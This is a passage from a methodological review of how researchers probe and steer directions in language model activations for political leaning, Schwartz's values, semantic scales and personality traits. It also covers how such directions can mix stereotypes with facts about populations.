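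Tam ran a simpler removal test, called ablation, by projecting only the probe's direction out of the activations at layer 18. The model then completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a neutral biography, but it continued "Medicare for All would" with a conservative argument, "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests the remaining lean may be spread throughout the weights, occupy other dimensions, or re-emerge in later layers. A new probe trained on the ablated activations could test the second explanation. If it still detected party, the ablation would have left partisan information in other dimensions.

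### When a readable direction can also steer

Kim and colleagues steered their models by adding each probe's weights to the output of its attention head. They generated 1,134 essays on nine issues, and GPT-4o rated the political slant of each. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely (0.91) with the average rating of ten people from across the political spectrum. The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 in Llama-2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Steering could change an essay's position as well as its tone. When steered to the right, Llama-2 wrote that marriage should be only between a man and a woman.

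Steering could also change the argument a model gave for the same position. Kim and colleagues asked Llama-2 about a nuclear energy law that Congress passed after the model's training data ended, and included a neutral summary of the law in the prompt. The model's text supported the law whether they steered it left or right. The left-steered text emphasised climate change and marginalised communities, while the right-steered text emphasised independence from Russia and China.

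The same study shows that steering doesn't always work in layers where probes predict well. A probe on one attention head in layer 26 of Llama-2 predicted the scores with a correlation of 0.84. Yet steering layers 22 to 32 had no effect on slant (−0.02), while steering earlier layers had a clear effect (0.54). The late layers may carry information that the model has already used, or there may be too little computation left to turn the change into a different argument.

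Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked for a measure that predicts when steering works, using 24 concepts that each had two classes of single-token answers. At each layer, Billa applied the matrix that the model uses after its last layer to choose the next token, and counted how often the correct token ranked first. The best score across layers predicted how much steering could change the answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The accuracy of a trained probe did not predict where steering would fail, because it was over 93 percent at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

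Billa's explanation is that the model's final step is roughly linear, so adding a direction d changes the next-token scores by about the scores d would produce alone. Steering therefore works when d raises the desired token's score relative to the others. Part of the reported correlation comes from concepts with scores near zero, which could hardly be steered. Without these concepts, the correlation is about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and 0.84 to 0.93 in three others.

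This measure may not work for ideology. Billa could steer factual concepts only in late layers, whereas ideology in Llama-2 could be steered only in earlier ones. This may be because a fact requires one word and a political essay requires a line of argument, but Billa tested no political concepts. Researchers still have to test steering directly, especially since the direction that best detects an attribute can be nearly perpendicular to the one that best changes it.

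### What steering changes in tweets, votes and pictures

Tam steered Llama 3.1 along the tweet direction on 150 political prompts. Given "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would", the left-steered output cited a study by the Economic Policy Institute that found benefits for workers, while the right-steered output cited a Cato Institute study that found costs for families. Some outputs also contained invented quotations. One had Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, calling Medicare for All "a massive tax increase on hardworking Americans". Tam could find no source for such statements, but the people quoted were real and usually belonged to the side Tam had steered towards. The direction evidently affects which authorities the outputs cite as well as the position they take.

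Steering sometimes produced the opposite of the intended slant. On "packing" the Supreme Court, a mainly Democratic proposal, the left-steered model's output quoted Barack Obama calling it a "grave threat" to democracy, while the right-steered model's output stated that a law adding justices would be constitutional. Tam gives examples but doesn't report how often each effect, including such reversals, occurred across the 150 prompts.

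The direction also affected answers to some questions with no explicit political content. When Tam asked for the best places to move to, steering left produced Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, and steering right produced Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa. Tam found no such effect on answers about cars and home energy. The city recommendations show that the direction includes cultural associations with each party as well as policy positions.

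In a follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam used the direction to score 84 prompts, some political and some not. The model answered all of them in a balanced way, but the prompts' average score was 0.169, compared with 0.080 for the average Republican tweet. If both sets of scores were read on the same scale, a neutral prompt such as one about steak could count as more Republican than a typical Republican tweet. The zero point doesn't carry over from tweets to prompts, which is a failure of scalar invariance.

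Tam concludes that alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences, cut the causal link between the partisan direction and the output. But steering the same trained model along that direction did change its output. Both findings can hold if the model's activations normally vary too little along the direction to affect the output, while steering shifts them much further. An effect from steering therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction.

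Zhang tested whether directions like those of Kim and colleagues affect other political tasks, using Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. In the first task, the models judged whether each of 240 statements leaned liberal or conservative. When steered left, Llama-2 called more of them conservative, as if judging from a position further left. Llama-3.1 mostly did the opposite. In both Llama-3.1 and Qwen, the effect reversed at one number of steered heads. Zhang summarises each effect as a correlation across seven steering strengths, which measures how consistent a trend is but not how large.

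In the second task, the models chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump while playing a liberal or a conservative. In the liberal role, they nearly always chose Biden, regardless of steering. In the conservative role, steering to the right made Llama-2 more likely to choose Biden, made Llama-3.1 more likely to choose Trump, as expected, and hardly changed Qwen's choices. Zhang suggests that voting depends on other representations, or that safety training makes the models less responsive to steering. Either way, the direction isn't a general control for political behaviour.

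The third task asked Llama-2 to rewrite the statements neutrally. Steering it left introduced phrases such as "systemic oppression", and steering it right sometimes made the text incoherent. Zhang's master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), extends the method to images, using a model that processes both text and pictures. A probe trained on politicians' names gave scores that correlated with DW-NOMINATE on official portraits (0.54) and on images politicians had tweeted (0.58). On ordinary photographs, it associated crowds, public transport and Pride symbols with liberals, and cowboys, cattle and gas stations with conservatives.

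Zhang acknowledges that the portrait result may come from recognising famous faces, and that the direction probably mixes ideology with party and politicians' identities. Zhang argues that the direction's success across so many tasks shows that the model has fused these into one political dimension, but a direction that contained several separate associations would also transfer to many tasks. The voting results suggest that at least some political behaviour depends on something other than this direction.

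### Four political dimensions

A single left–right direction assumes that views on different subjects go together, which surveys show is untrue in most countries. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, therefore computed separate directions for four dimensions:

| Dimension | Left pole | Right pole |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
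| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

A direction computed from all four kinds of examples is roughly an average of the four directions. A text that supports both redistribution and strong state authority can then get the same middle score as a text with no political content. Hu and colleagues give the example of France's National Front, which people usually describe as far right although it supports some left-wing economic policies.

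Hu and colleagues extracted directions from eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, using left-wing and right-wing statements that GPT-4o wrote about 970 news headlines. A single left–right probe did nearly as well as separate probes on new statements from the same source. On statements based on a political quiz and a media-bias test, the single probe's accuracy fell while the separate probes stayed accurate. This is good evidence that a single axis can perform well on familiar examples because of how their topics and positions happen to be combined.

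Hu and colleagues found that the directions for "equality" and "authority", which belong to opposite political sides, had a cosine similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 of a Llama model and −0.17 by layer 28. This change comes from the model, since they used the same method at both layers, although they describe it as their method separating confused concepts. Left and right statements also overlap almost completely in the early layers, so the 0.85 may reflect phrasing that GPT-4o used for both concepts.

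Even with four dimensions, the meanings of "left" and "right" remain open to interpretation. The civil dimension puts liberty on the left and authority on the right, but its topics include guns, where American conservatives usually argue for liberty. A direction built from such examples partly reflects how the researchers defined "left" and "right."

### Party, position or vocabulary

These directions could track which party the author belongs to, which policies the text supports, or which words and cultural references each side uses. In most American political text, these three coincide. A set of texts that varies the three independently, as in the earlier example of memos and stories, would separate them. The table shows how each kind of direction would score three such texts.

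| Text | Tracks author's party | Tracks policy position | Tracks vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Republican's holiday greeting | Republican | Neutral | Neutral |
| A Democrat's plainly worded case for restricting abortion | Democratic | Republican | Neutral |
| An anonymous case for public health insurance that appeals to freedom and taxpayers | Neutral | Democratic | Republican |

Tam trained the probe on party labels, so its AUC measures at most how well it predicts the party of a tweet's author, and even that may depend on recognising particular authors. Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many narrower features, and five of the ten features that contributed most to predicting party were recognisable talking points. One responded to attacks on the Biden administration, which are as much a sign of being in opposition as of being conservative. Tam acknowledges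 that the direction is whatever separates the two parties' tweets and may not match other ideas of political leaning.

Kim and colleagues have better evidence that their directions involve policy positions, because steering changed the positions expressed in the models' essays and the probes transferred to news outlets. But steering also changed the essays' vocabulary and arguments, and GPT-4o rated their overall slant. Having raters judge position separately from wording would show how much of the effect is a change of position.

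The results suggest that these directions measure association with one side of American politics. The models do represent this association, since the directions transfer from politicians to news outlets and can change what the models write. None of the studies separates ideology, meaning the policy views of a person or text, from party and style. DW-NOMINATE can't isolate ideology either, because its scores are based on votes, which party discipline also influences.

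## How relations between directions compare with human values and judgments

A researcher who has directions for several values can test them as a group. If the directions measure the values, directions for values that people tend to hold together should point in similar ways, and directions for conflicting values should point in opposite ways. This test applies Cronbach and Meehl's network of laws to geometry, using the cosine between two directions in place of the correlation between two tests. Predictions about which values go together and which conflict can come from a psychological theory or from data on people.

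### Schwartz's circle of values

The most detailed prediction comes from Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges basic human values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, and opposite values conflict. *Whose Values?* (2025) reports that the original ten values were based on samples of 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, and a later version with 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel, so the boundaries between values are partly a matter of choice.

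Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, turned the circle into numbers. They used Schwartz's 19 values plus "universalism: objectivity", which other researchers had added, and spaced the 20 values 18 degrees apart. If two values are k steps apart, their directions should have a cosine of

cos(18° × k)

For example, societal security and obedience to rules are next to tradition on the circle, and each has a predicted cosine of 0.95 with it. Caring for one's own group is a quarter of the way round from tradition, with a predicted cosine of 0, and independent thought is directly opposite tradition, with a predicted cosine of −1.

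To extract the directions, Abootorabi and colleagues assembled 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that is supposed to be neutral about it. About 97 percent come from an existing collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its human-written premise as the answer that expresses the value. A language model then wrote the supposedly neutral answer, following one of six strategies, such as objecting to the cost or giving a counterexample. In a check of 100 generated answers, 89 were valid.

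Abootorabi and colleagues computed a vector for each of 20 values, using 200 sampled examples per value. Nearly all the vectors contrast human-written answers with machine-written ones, so they probably share a component that has nothing to do with values. The researchers therefore subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one before computing the cosines for the 190 pairs of values.

Centring makes the vectors add up to zero. If they are also equally long, the average cosine between different values is −1/19, whatever the model represents. Some values will always look opposed, so the only evidence for the theory is whether they are the ones it predicts.

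### How closely the directions fit the circle

The table gives rank correlations between the measured and predicted cosines, where 1 means the pairs are in exactly the predicted order. The gains are in percentage points and measure how much more often the model chose the answer expressing the target value when steered. Base models are trained only to predict text, and instruction-tuned models are then trained further to follow instructions.

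| How the vector is found | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Gain, Qwen base | Gain, Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From activations: sparse autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| From activations: difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| From activations: rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| From activations: learned path | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
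| For the output: optimised on answers | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| For the output: optimised on preferences | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| For the output: estimated training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| No steering: average activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | | |

Vectors derived from activations fit the circle moderately well, while vectors optimised for the output hardly fit it. The unsteered activations also have some of the circular structure. Their row uses the average activation for the answers expressing each value. Contrasting those answers with the negative ones roughly doubles the correlation.

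The fit improves with size within a model family. For difference-in-means vectors, it rises from 0.25 to 0.46 between the 0.8-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, and from 0.13 to 0.41 between the 1-billion and 12-billion versions of Gemma-3. Size matters less across families, as Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters reaches 0.33, about the same as Qwen3.5 with 2 billion. The paper lists two figures for difference-in-means vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.50 when comparing methods and 0.37 when comparing models, without explaining the difference, so small differences between families may not mean much.

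Instruction tuning lowered the correlation for every method. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that this training disturbs the value structure a model learns from text. The fall for difference-in-means vectors, from 0.46 to 0.24, is much larger than the change from resampling the examples (0.46 to 0.44), so it is probably real for this model. But Abootorabi and colleagues compared only one base model with its tuned version. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, report that value vectors from several instruction-tuned models do reproduce relations from Schwartz's theory. They extracted the vectors from the models' answers to real users' questions, so the choice of examples may also affect how much of the structure appears.

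### Why vectors that steer alike can differ in geometry

On Qwen, the vector optimised on answers steers about as well as the sparse-autoencoder vector, but its relations to the other values are close to random. Abootorabi and colleagues attribute this to how each method finds its vector. The difference in means depends on where the model places texts that express the value. Optimisation can produce any vector that makes the model choose the right answer, including one that bypasses the model's representation of the value.

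The angle between two directions can change greatly without changing how they steer the model, as a made-up example shows. Suppose activations have three coordinates and the later layers ignore the third. Two compatible values have the directions (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, −0.5, 0), with a cosine of 0.6. An optimiser could instead return (1, 0.5, 2) and (1, −0.5, −2), which have the same steering effects but a cosine of −0.62, so the two values would look opposed.

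Venkatesh and Kurapath found a similar mismatch in real models when they compared difference-in-means vectors for five traits with vectors from principal component analysis. The cosines between the two kinds of vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the vectors' effects on the trait scores differed by no more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effects would also differ little if both were small, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears from the cosines.

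Abootorabi and colleagues claim that the two kinds of method steer comparably well, which holds for Qwen but not for Llama. On Llama, three of the methods based on activations gained 18 to 20 points, while the optimised vectors gained 6 to 8. The optimised vectors may also be unstable. If optimising the same value on two samples of examples gave two unrelated vectors, their cosines with other values would be mostly noise, and a correlation near zero would be little evidence about shortcuts. Comparing each vector with its counterpart from a fresh sample would test this, but they report only that the correlations with the theory stay near zero.

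### What a correlation of 0.5 supports

The square of the linear correlation is the share of variation that the circle accounts for. The best vectors on the base Qwen model have a linear correlation of 0.51, so the circle accounts for 26 percent of the variation in their cosines. The share is 6 percent for difference-in-means vectors in the instruction-tuned model, which is closer to what people use.

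Abootorabi and colleagues point out that even questionnaires recover the circle of values only approximately, so no one should expect a perfect match. But they don't report how well human data would score on the same 190 predictions. Psychologists usually compare a two-dimensional map of the measured values with the theoretical one, and *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) notes that they typically require a congruence coefficient above .85. That threshold can't be compared with a rank correlation, which is a different statistic. Reporting a congruence coefficient for the directions would allow a comparison with studies of people.

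The significance tests also need correcting. Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for the correlation of 0.51, using a standard test that treats the 190 cosines as independent observations. The cosines aren't independent, because they come from only 20 vectors, and changing one vector changes 19 cosines. A better test shuffles the names of the 20 values many times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one.

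The correction makes little difference to the main result. Every value in a perfect circle has the same set of predicted cosines, so the linear correlations from shuffling have a standard deviation of at most about 0.077, compared with 0.073 in the standard test. A correlation of 0.51 is more than six standard deviations from zero either way, so the fit is very unlikely to be chance, although the exact p-value isn't reliable.

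However, a correlation can exceed chance without the values forming a circle. Suppose a model only divided the values into two opposed groups, with every cosine 1 within a group and −1 between the groups. One group contains the ten values from independent thought round to societal security, which mostly concern a person's own interests. The other contains the ten from tradition round to objectivity, which mostly concern other people and shared norms. The rank correlation with Schwartz's circle would still be 0.55, higher than any in the table.

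Real directions probably have more structure than that, and plots of the Qwen and Llama vectors show some of it. But the overall correlation can't distinguish a noisy circle from a contrast between self-interest and concern for others. A more specific test would look only at pairs within each half and check whether close neighbours still have higher cosines than distant ones.

Abootorabi and colleagues repeated their analysis with a different theory, which divides six moral foundations into two families. For vectors from activations, cosine similarity was 0.04 to 0.10 higher within families than between them. This evidence is weak because there are only 15 ways to divide six foundations into families of two and four, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in 15.

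### How the labels can bring the theory into the data

The circle could also come from the labels, because the arguments often express several values at once. Abootorabi and colleagues made 25,517 pairs from the collection's 9,324 arguments, an average of at least 2.7 per argument. If people who argue for tradition often appeal to security too, the examples for the two values will have similar content.

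Suppose that the model represents two values along perpendicular directions a and b, each of length 1, and that a share q of the examples for each value also expresses the other. The extracted vectors are then a + qb and b + qa, and their cosine is

2q / (1 + q²)

When q is 30 percent, the cosine is 0.55, even though the model treats the values as unrelated. Neighbouring values are the most likely to occur together, so this overlap can produce part of a circle.

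To check for this, Abootorabi and colleagues built a set of examples that favoured arguments with a single label. On Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for the difference in means and from 0.51 to 0.31 for the sparse autoencoder. The correlation for unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, and the researchers attribute the decline partly to the change in the mix of examples. But about half of the new examples still had several labels, so the correlations might fall further if every example had only one.

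They also had a language model paraphrase every question and answer. The correlation stayed at 0.46 for the difference in means and fell slightly, to 0.44, for the sparse autoencoder. The exact wording therefore doesn't explain the result, but overlap between values still could, because paraphrasing doesn't remove that overlap.

The labels depend on theory in other ways as well. The crowdworkers chose from 54 narrower values that researchers had already grouped into the 20 categories, and a language model matched most of the remaining 3 percent of examples to Schwartz's categories. Some categories, such as universalism towards nature and universalism towards people who are different, are divisions of one broader value. If a model gives related texts similar activations, these categories will look like neighbours whether or not the model arranges the values in a circle.

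A useful control would be to count how often each pair of labels occurs together in the data, and see whether those counts predict the cosines as well as the circle does. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) used similar controls when training a classifier to detect Schwartz's values in sentences, comparing the true circle with a randomly ordered one and with a graph of which labels occurred together. Building the true circle into the training helped no more than building in the random one. Only the true circle improved the predictions' fit to the theory when it was used to adjust the finished classifier's predictions. This improvement partly follows from the method, because the adjustment penalises predicting opposite values together and the measure of fit rewards avoiding such pairs.

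Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle, is also less settled than Abootorabi and colleagues imply by calling it culturally universal and treating it as ground truth. Yeste and Rosso describe broad support for the circle across cultures, while *Whose Values?* acknowledges reasons to criticise it. In 2008, Schwartz, Eldad Davidov and Peter Schmidt reported that they could distinguish only seven of the ten original values in European survey data. A model that fails to distinguish two neighbouring values may therefore resemble people more closely than the ideal circle does.

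### Transfer from one value to another

Abootorabi and colleagues also tested whether steering towards one value changes the model's choices on other values as the circle predicts. For each of the 380 ordered pairs, they steered towards one value and measured how much more often the model chose answers expressing the other. They subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average increase, because some vectors raise scores on every value and some values are easy to raise.

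For vectors derived from activations, the remaining effect tended to fall with distance around the circle. The optimised vectors showed little of this pattern on Qwen and the reverse on Llama, where opposite values tended to gain more than neighbours. Across the seven methods and two models, a vector set's fit to the circle had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how well its transfer followed the circle. The gain on the target value predicted transfer almost as well (0.78), and 14 observations are too few to show whether the two correlations differ.

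This test measures the model's choices rather than cosines, so it shows that the geometry affects the model's behavior, but it doesn't solve the problem of overlapping labels. If the examples used to extract a "tradition" vector also express security, steering with that vector should make the model choose more answers that express security. Each effect also rests on few questions, because the test set has only 20 of the 200 examples for each value.

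### Comparisons with people's own ratings

Other researchers have compared directions with human judgments rather than with an ideal shape. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. Each word received an average of 24 ratings per scale. For each of 32 scales, Kozlowski and Boutyline built a direction from ten pairs of antonyms and projected the activations for the 360 words onto it.

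In Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters, the projections correlated with the average survey ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. The cosines between directions also predicted which scales had correlated ratings in the survey. If people tend to rate beautiful things as soft, the model's directions for beautiful and soft tend to be close. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) found a correlation of 0.76 between the cosines and the survey correlations in an earlier study, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, which examined the fixed vectors that models assign to words before the first layer.

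Much of this agreement may come from whether people consider something good or bad. Three dimensions account for most of the variation in the survey ratings, and the largest is good versus bad. The model's largest dimension matched it closely, while the second and third matched their human counterparts less well. Two scales can therefore have similar directions simply because both have a pleasant and an unpleasant end. A direction for "traditional" could lie partly along the good-bad dimension if the training text tends to praise or criticise tradition.

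Kozlowski and Boutyline then steered the activations of one word at a time and asked the model which of two antonyms it associated with the word. For instance, moving "piano" towards beautiful could make the model more likely to call it soft. The size of these side effects was proportional to the cosine between the two directions. They were far smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so was the intended effect. The larger model seems less responsive to this kind of steering in general, and doesn't necessarily keep the concepts further apart.

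Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found that cosines were poor predictors of the side effects of steering. The tasks may explain the difference. Choosing between "soft" and "hard" for a single word depends fairly directly on how the model represents that word, whereas the behaviours Ong and colleagues measured emerge over a whole answer.

The match also depends on how one measures angles. Kozlowski and colleagues tried whitening, which rescales the space so that the words vary equally in every direction. Whitening reduced agreement with human ratings by about 20 percent. Ordinary cosine worked better for these scales, but researchers have to test that choice for each new set of directions.

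Average ratings are less meaningful where people disagree. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped the liberal–conservative scale from the earlier study because its ratings varied too much for a reliable estimate. The method therefore couldn't validate the scale closest to a political direction. An average over all Americans would also have hidden the difference between how liberals and conservatives see the same word.

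Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, made a larger comparison with stronger statistics. They used 77 million ratings of fictional characters on traits such as cowardly–brave to measure how 385 traits correlate across characters, then compared these correlations with the similarities between the corresponding directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two sets of values correlated at 0.77, and none of 10,000 random shuffles of the traits produced a correlation near that. Removing pairs of traits that people treat as near-synonyms lowered the correlation only to 0.71. Trait relations computed from random halves of the human data agreed almost perfectly (0.998), so disagreement among the raters doesn't explain why the correlation between the human data and the model is below 1.

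Some of the agreement with human ratings may come from the prompts. To elicit cunning behaviour, Geng and colleagues told the model to be a character with one of the highest human ratings for cunning, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*. Traits that go together in the ratings tend to share characters, which makes their directions more similar. On a matched set of 220 traits, the correlation was 0.78 with the characters' names and 0.64 without them, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on the names.

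Researchers could test the "traditional" direction in the same way by computing separate directions for religiosity, national pride, respect for authority and the other survey markers, then comparing the cosines with correlations among people. These correlations can have opposite signs across countries and within one country, so researchers would have to choose which to use. If the cosines matched only the correlations across countries, the model would have learned how national averages differ rather than which attitudes its users are likely to combine. Geng and colleagues caution that even a close match doesn't show that the model uses the geometry.

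### Causal graphs of a model's values

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, studied relations between values using a model's answers instead of the angles between directions. They gave questionnaires to two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, while assigning them 100 roles and amplifying 25 internal features one at a time. An algorithm then inferred a graph from patterns in the answers. An arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should change the second.

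Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures differ from human ones. But they had GPT-4o draw their reference graph, guided by Schwartz's theory and common sense, instead of deriving it from data on people. Several of the 17 "values", such as anxiety disorder and breadth of interest, aren't values, and Schwartz's theory doesn't cover how those should be related.

The table shows how often other values changed on new roles and questions when a target value changed. In a good graph, values linked to the target should change much more often than unlinked values.

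| Model and method of steering | Inferred graph: linked | Inferred graph: not linked | GPT-4o's graph: linked | GPT-4o's graph: not linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama, roles | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama, features | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The inferred graphs have some predictive power, although values they don't link to the target still changed about half the time. GPT-4o's graph did worse than no prediction, since the values it linked to the target changed less often than the others. This shows that GPT-4o's predictions about these two models were poor, but it can't show how the models compare with people.

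The arrows may not be causal either, because a role such as "maintenance engineer" can change several values at once, and the algorithm may link values that have no effect on each other. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their steering often affected more than the target value. In Gemma, roles changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values, while features changed 4.3.

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models sort the same 140 moral statements from highest to lowest priority. They compared how the statements related to each other in the two sets of rankings, and they describe the human result as specific to their statements and sample. Models with a good overall match could still differ from people on particular groups of values. A set of directions with a high average correlation could likewise place most values correctly but tradition wrongly,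 so a researcher who wants to use the "tradition" direction should check its 19 cosines with the other directions.

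## Telling a stereotype from a fact about a population

Directions for adjectives and character traits can closely match people's ratings, but those ratings measure what people associate with a word or a fictional character. A direction named after a group of real people could match beliefs about the group just as closely, even if those beliefs are inaccurate.

### Why text teaches both

A language model needs to learn both facts about a population and stereotypes of it to predict text. It needs to have learned what devout women in Cairo write to continue a forum post by one of them, and what thriller writers imagine about such women to continue a thriller in which one is a minor character. The two kinds of text share much of their vocabulary, so a direction derived from examples of both will mix facts with stereotypes.

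Using only text by members of the group may not solve the problem. Snefjella, Schmidtke and Kuperman (2018), in *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, searched 40 million tweets for the words that best distinguish Canadian from American users. Raters saw the 120 most distinctive words from one country and judged the personality of someone who used them. Across 30 traits, the differences between the two imagined people correlated .85 with the differences between national stereotypes of Canadians and Americans, but were unrelated (−.04) to the differences in how Canadians and Americans describe their own personalities.

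Raters who recognised the American words may simply have applied the stereotype of Americans. But in a replication with shuffled words, added emojis and no strongly racialised slang, the correlation with the stereotypes was still .77, even though more raters took the author of the Canadian words for an American (36) than for a Canadian (18). The differences between the two imagined authors shrank by more than half.

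Selecting distinctive words and computing a difference in means both discard what two groups share. A direction built from Canadian and American tweets could therefore be misleading about what Canadians and Americans are like, even if it accurately reflects how they write.

### Beliefs about national character

For *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (2005), Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues asked 3,989 people, mostly college students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 traits. They compared these descriptions with personality questionnaires in which 25,732 people in 30 cultures rated themselves, and with others in which 11,479 people in 47 cultures were rated by someone who knew them.

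The descriptions had almost no relation to the measured traits, with a median correlation of .04. They also varied far more between cultures than the measurements did. Raters placed the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points above the typical Indonesian on conscientiousness, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. In the questionnaires filled in by acquaintances, the largest measured difference between any two cultures was 8 points.

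Yet the average descriptions were very reliable. Two raters from one culture agreed only weakly (a median of .17), but each culture had about 81 raters. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k ratings that correlate r with each other gives

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) = (81 × .17) / (1 + 80 × .17) = .94

This is also the median that Terracciano and colleagues report for the 30 traits. Averaging removed the raters' individual quirks but kept the belief they shared, which was wrong. Averaging over contrast examples from several writers likewise removes individual quirks and keeps shared beliefs.

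These raters were describing their own culture, so having group members write or check the contrast examples doesn't guarantee accuracy. A member who describes "a typical person here" may supply the stereotype, so asking members about themselves is safer.

Critics object that people answering personality questionnaires may judge their own punctuality against that of their compatriots, which would hide a real difference between two countries. Acquaintances who rate them could use the same local standard. Snefjella and colleagues consider the questionnaire averages valid on present evidence but describe the debate as unsettled. Self-reports and acquaintances' reports agreed on most traits, and related cultures such as Germany and Austria had similar profiles, both of which support the averages. *The inaccuracy of national character stereotypes* (McCrae et al., 2013) defended the averages and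 again found that they were only weakly related to stereotypes in 26 cultures. Scalar invariance remains a problem, because if survey scores aren't comparable between countries, a mismatch with people's beliefs doesn't prove the beliefs wrong.

### Stereotypes that are partly accurate

Stereotypes about men and women are more accurate than national ones. People around the world describe women as warmer and men as more assertive, and Terracciano and colleagues note that personality questionnaires show small differences in the same directions. Discover's *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes*, summarizing work by McCrae and colleagues, says that people judge age and sex differences fairly well but that their picture of national differences is largely illusory. Regional stereotypes within a country can also be wrong. According to *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study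 of the personality-and-culture relationship* (2023), both Italians and foreigners see southern Italians as warmer than northern ones, but ratings of actual people show no difference.

Political stereotypes tend to get the direction of a difference right but its size wrong. For *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) gave 2,212 Americans a questionnaire about five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Participants answered some parts as themselves and others as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. They correctly expected liberals to care more about harm and fairness, and conservatives to care more about the other three.

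Participants expected liberals and conservatives to differ about twice as much as they did. In the ten scores that Graham and colleagues list, the two groups differed by an average of 0.68 points on a six-point scale, and participants expected a difference of 1.34. Even people who called themselves strongly liberal or strongly conservative differed by only 1.00. (The paper's text gives slightly different averages of 0.57, 1.41 and 0.98.) Liberals exaggerated most, and people on both sides also exaggerated their own side's views. The participants were volunteers on a research website, but a comparison with a nationally representative survey also showed exaggeration.

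Exaggerating the difference between two groups hides how much they overlap. On one measure of concern about harm, liberals averaged 4.00 and conservatives 3.43, with standard deviations of 0.80 and 0.95. If the answers follow bell curves, a randomly chosen conservative cares more about harm than a randomly chosen liberal 32 percent of the time. Participants expected averages of 3.77 for liberals and 2.46 for conservatives. With those averages and the same standard deviations, the figure would be 15 percent.

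The believed and real differences in those ten scores correlate at .98, because doubling every difference leaves a correlation unchanged. The differences represented in a model that had learned only the stereotype would therefore correlate almost perfectly with the real ones.

### Comparing steered answers with facts and beliefs

To tell whether a direction represents a stereotype or a fact about a population, a researcher needs the group's own answers to a set of questions, other people's beliefs about those answers, and the model's answers when steered. The table shows invented results for one statement, "Employers should close on religious holidays", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

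| Source of answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular people | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 2.65 | 1.24 |
| Traditional people | 10% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 20% | 3.35 | 1.24 |
| Outsiders' belief about traditional people | 0% | 5% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 4.05 | 0.80 |
| Model steered strongly towards "traditional" | 0% | 0% | 10% | 70% | 20% | 4.10 | 0.54 |
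| Model steered weakly towards "traditional" | 0% | 0% | 65% | 35% | 0% | 3.35 | 0.48 |

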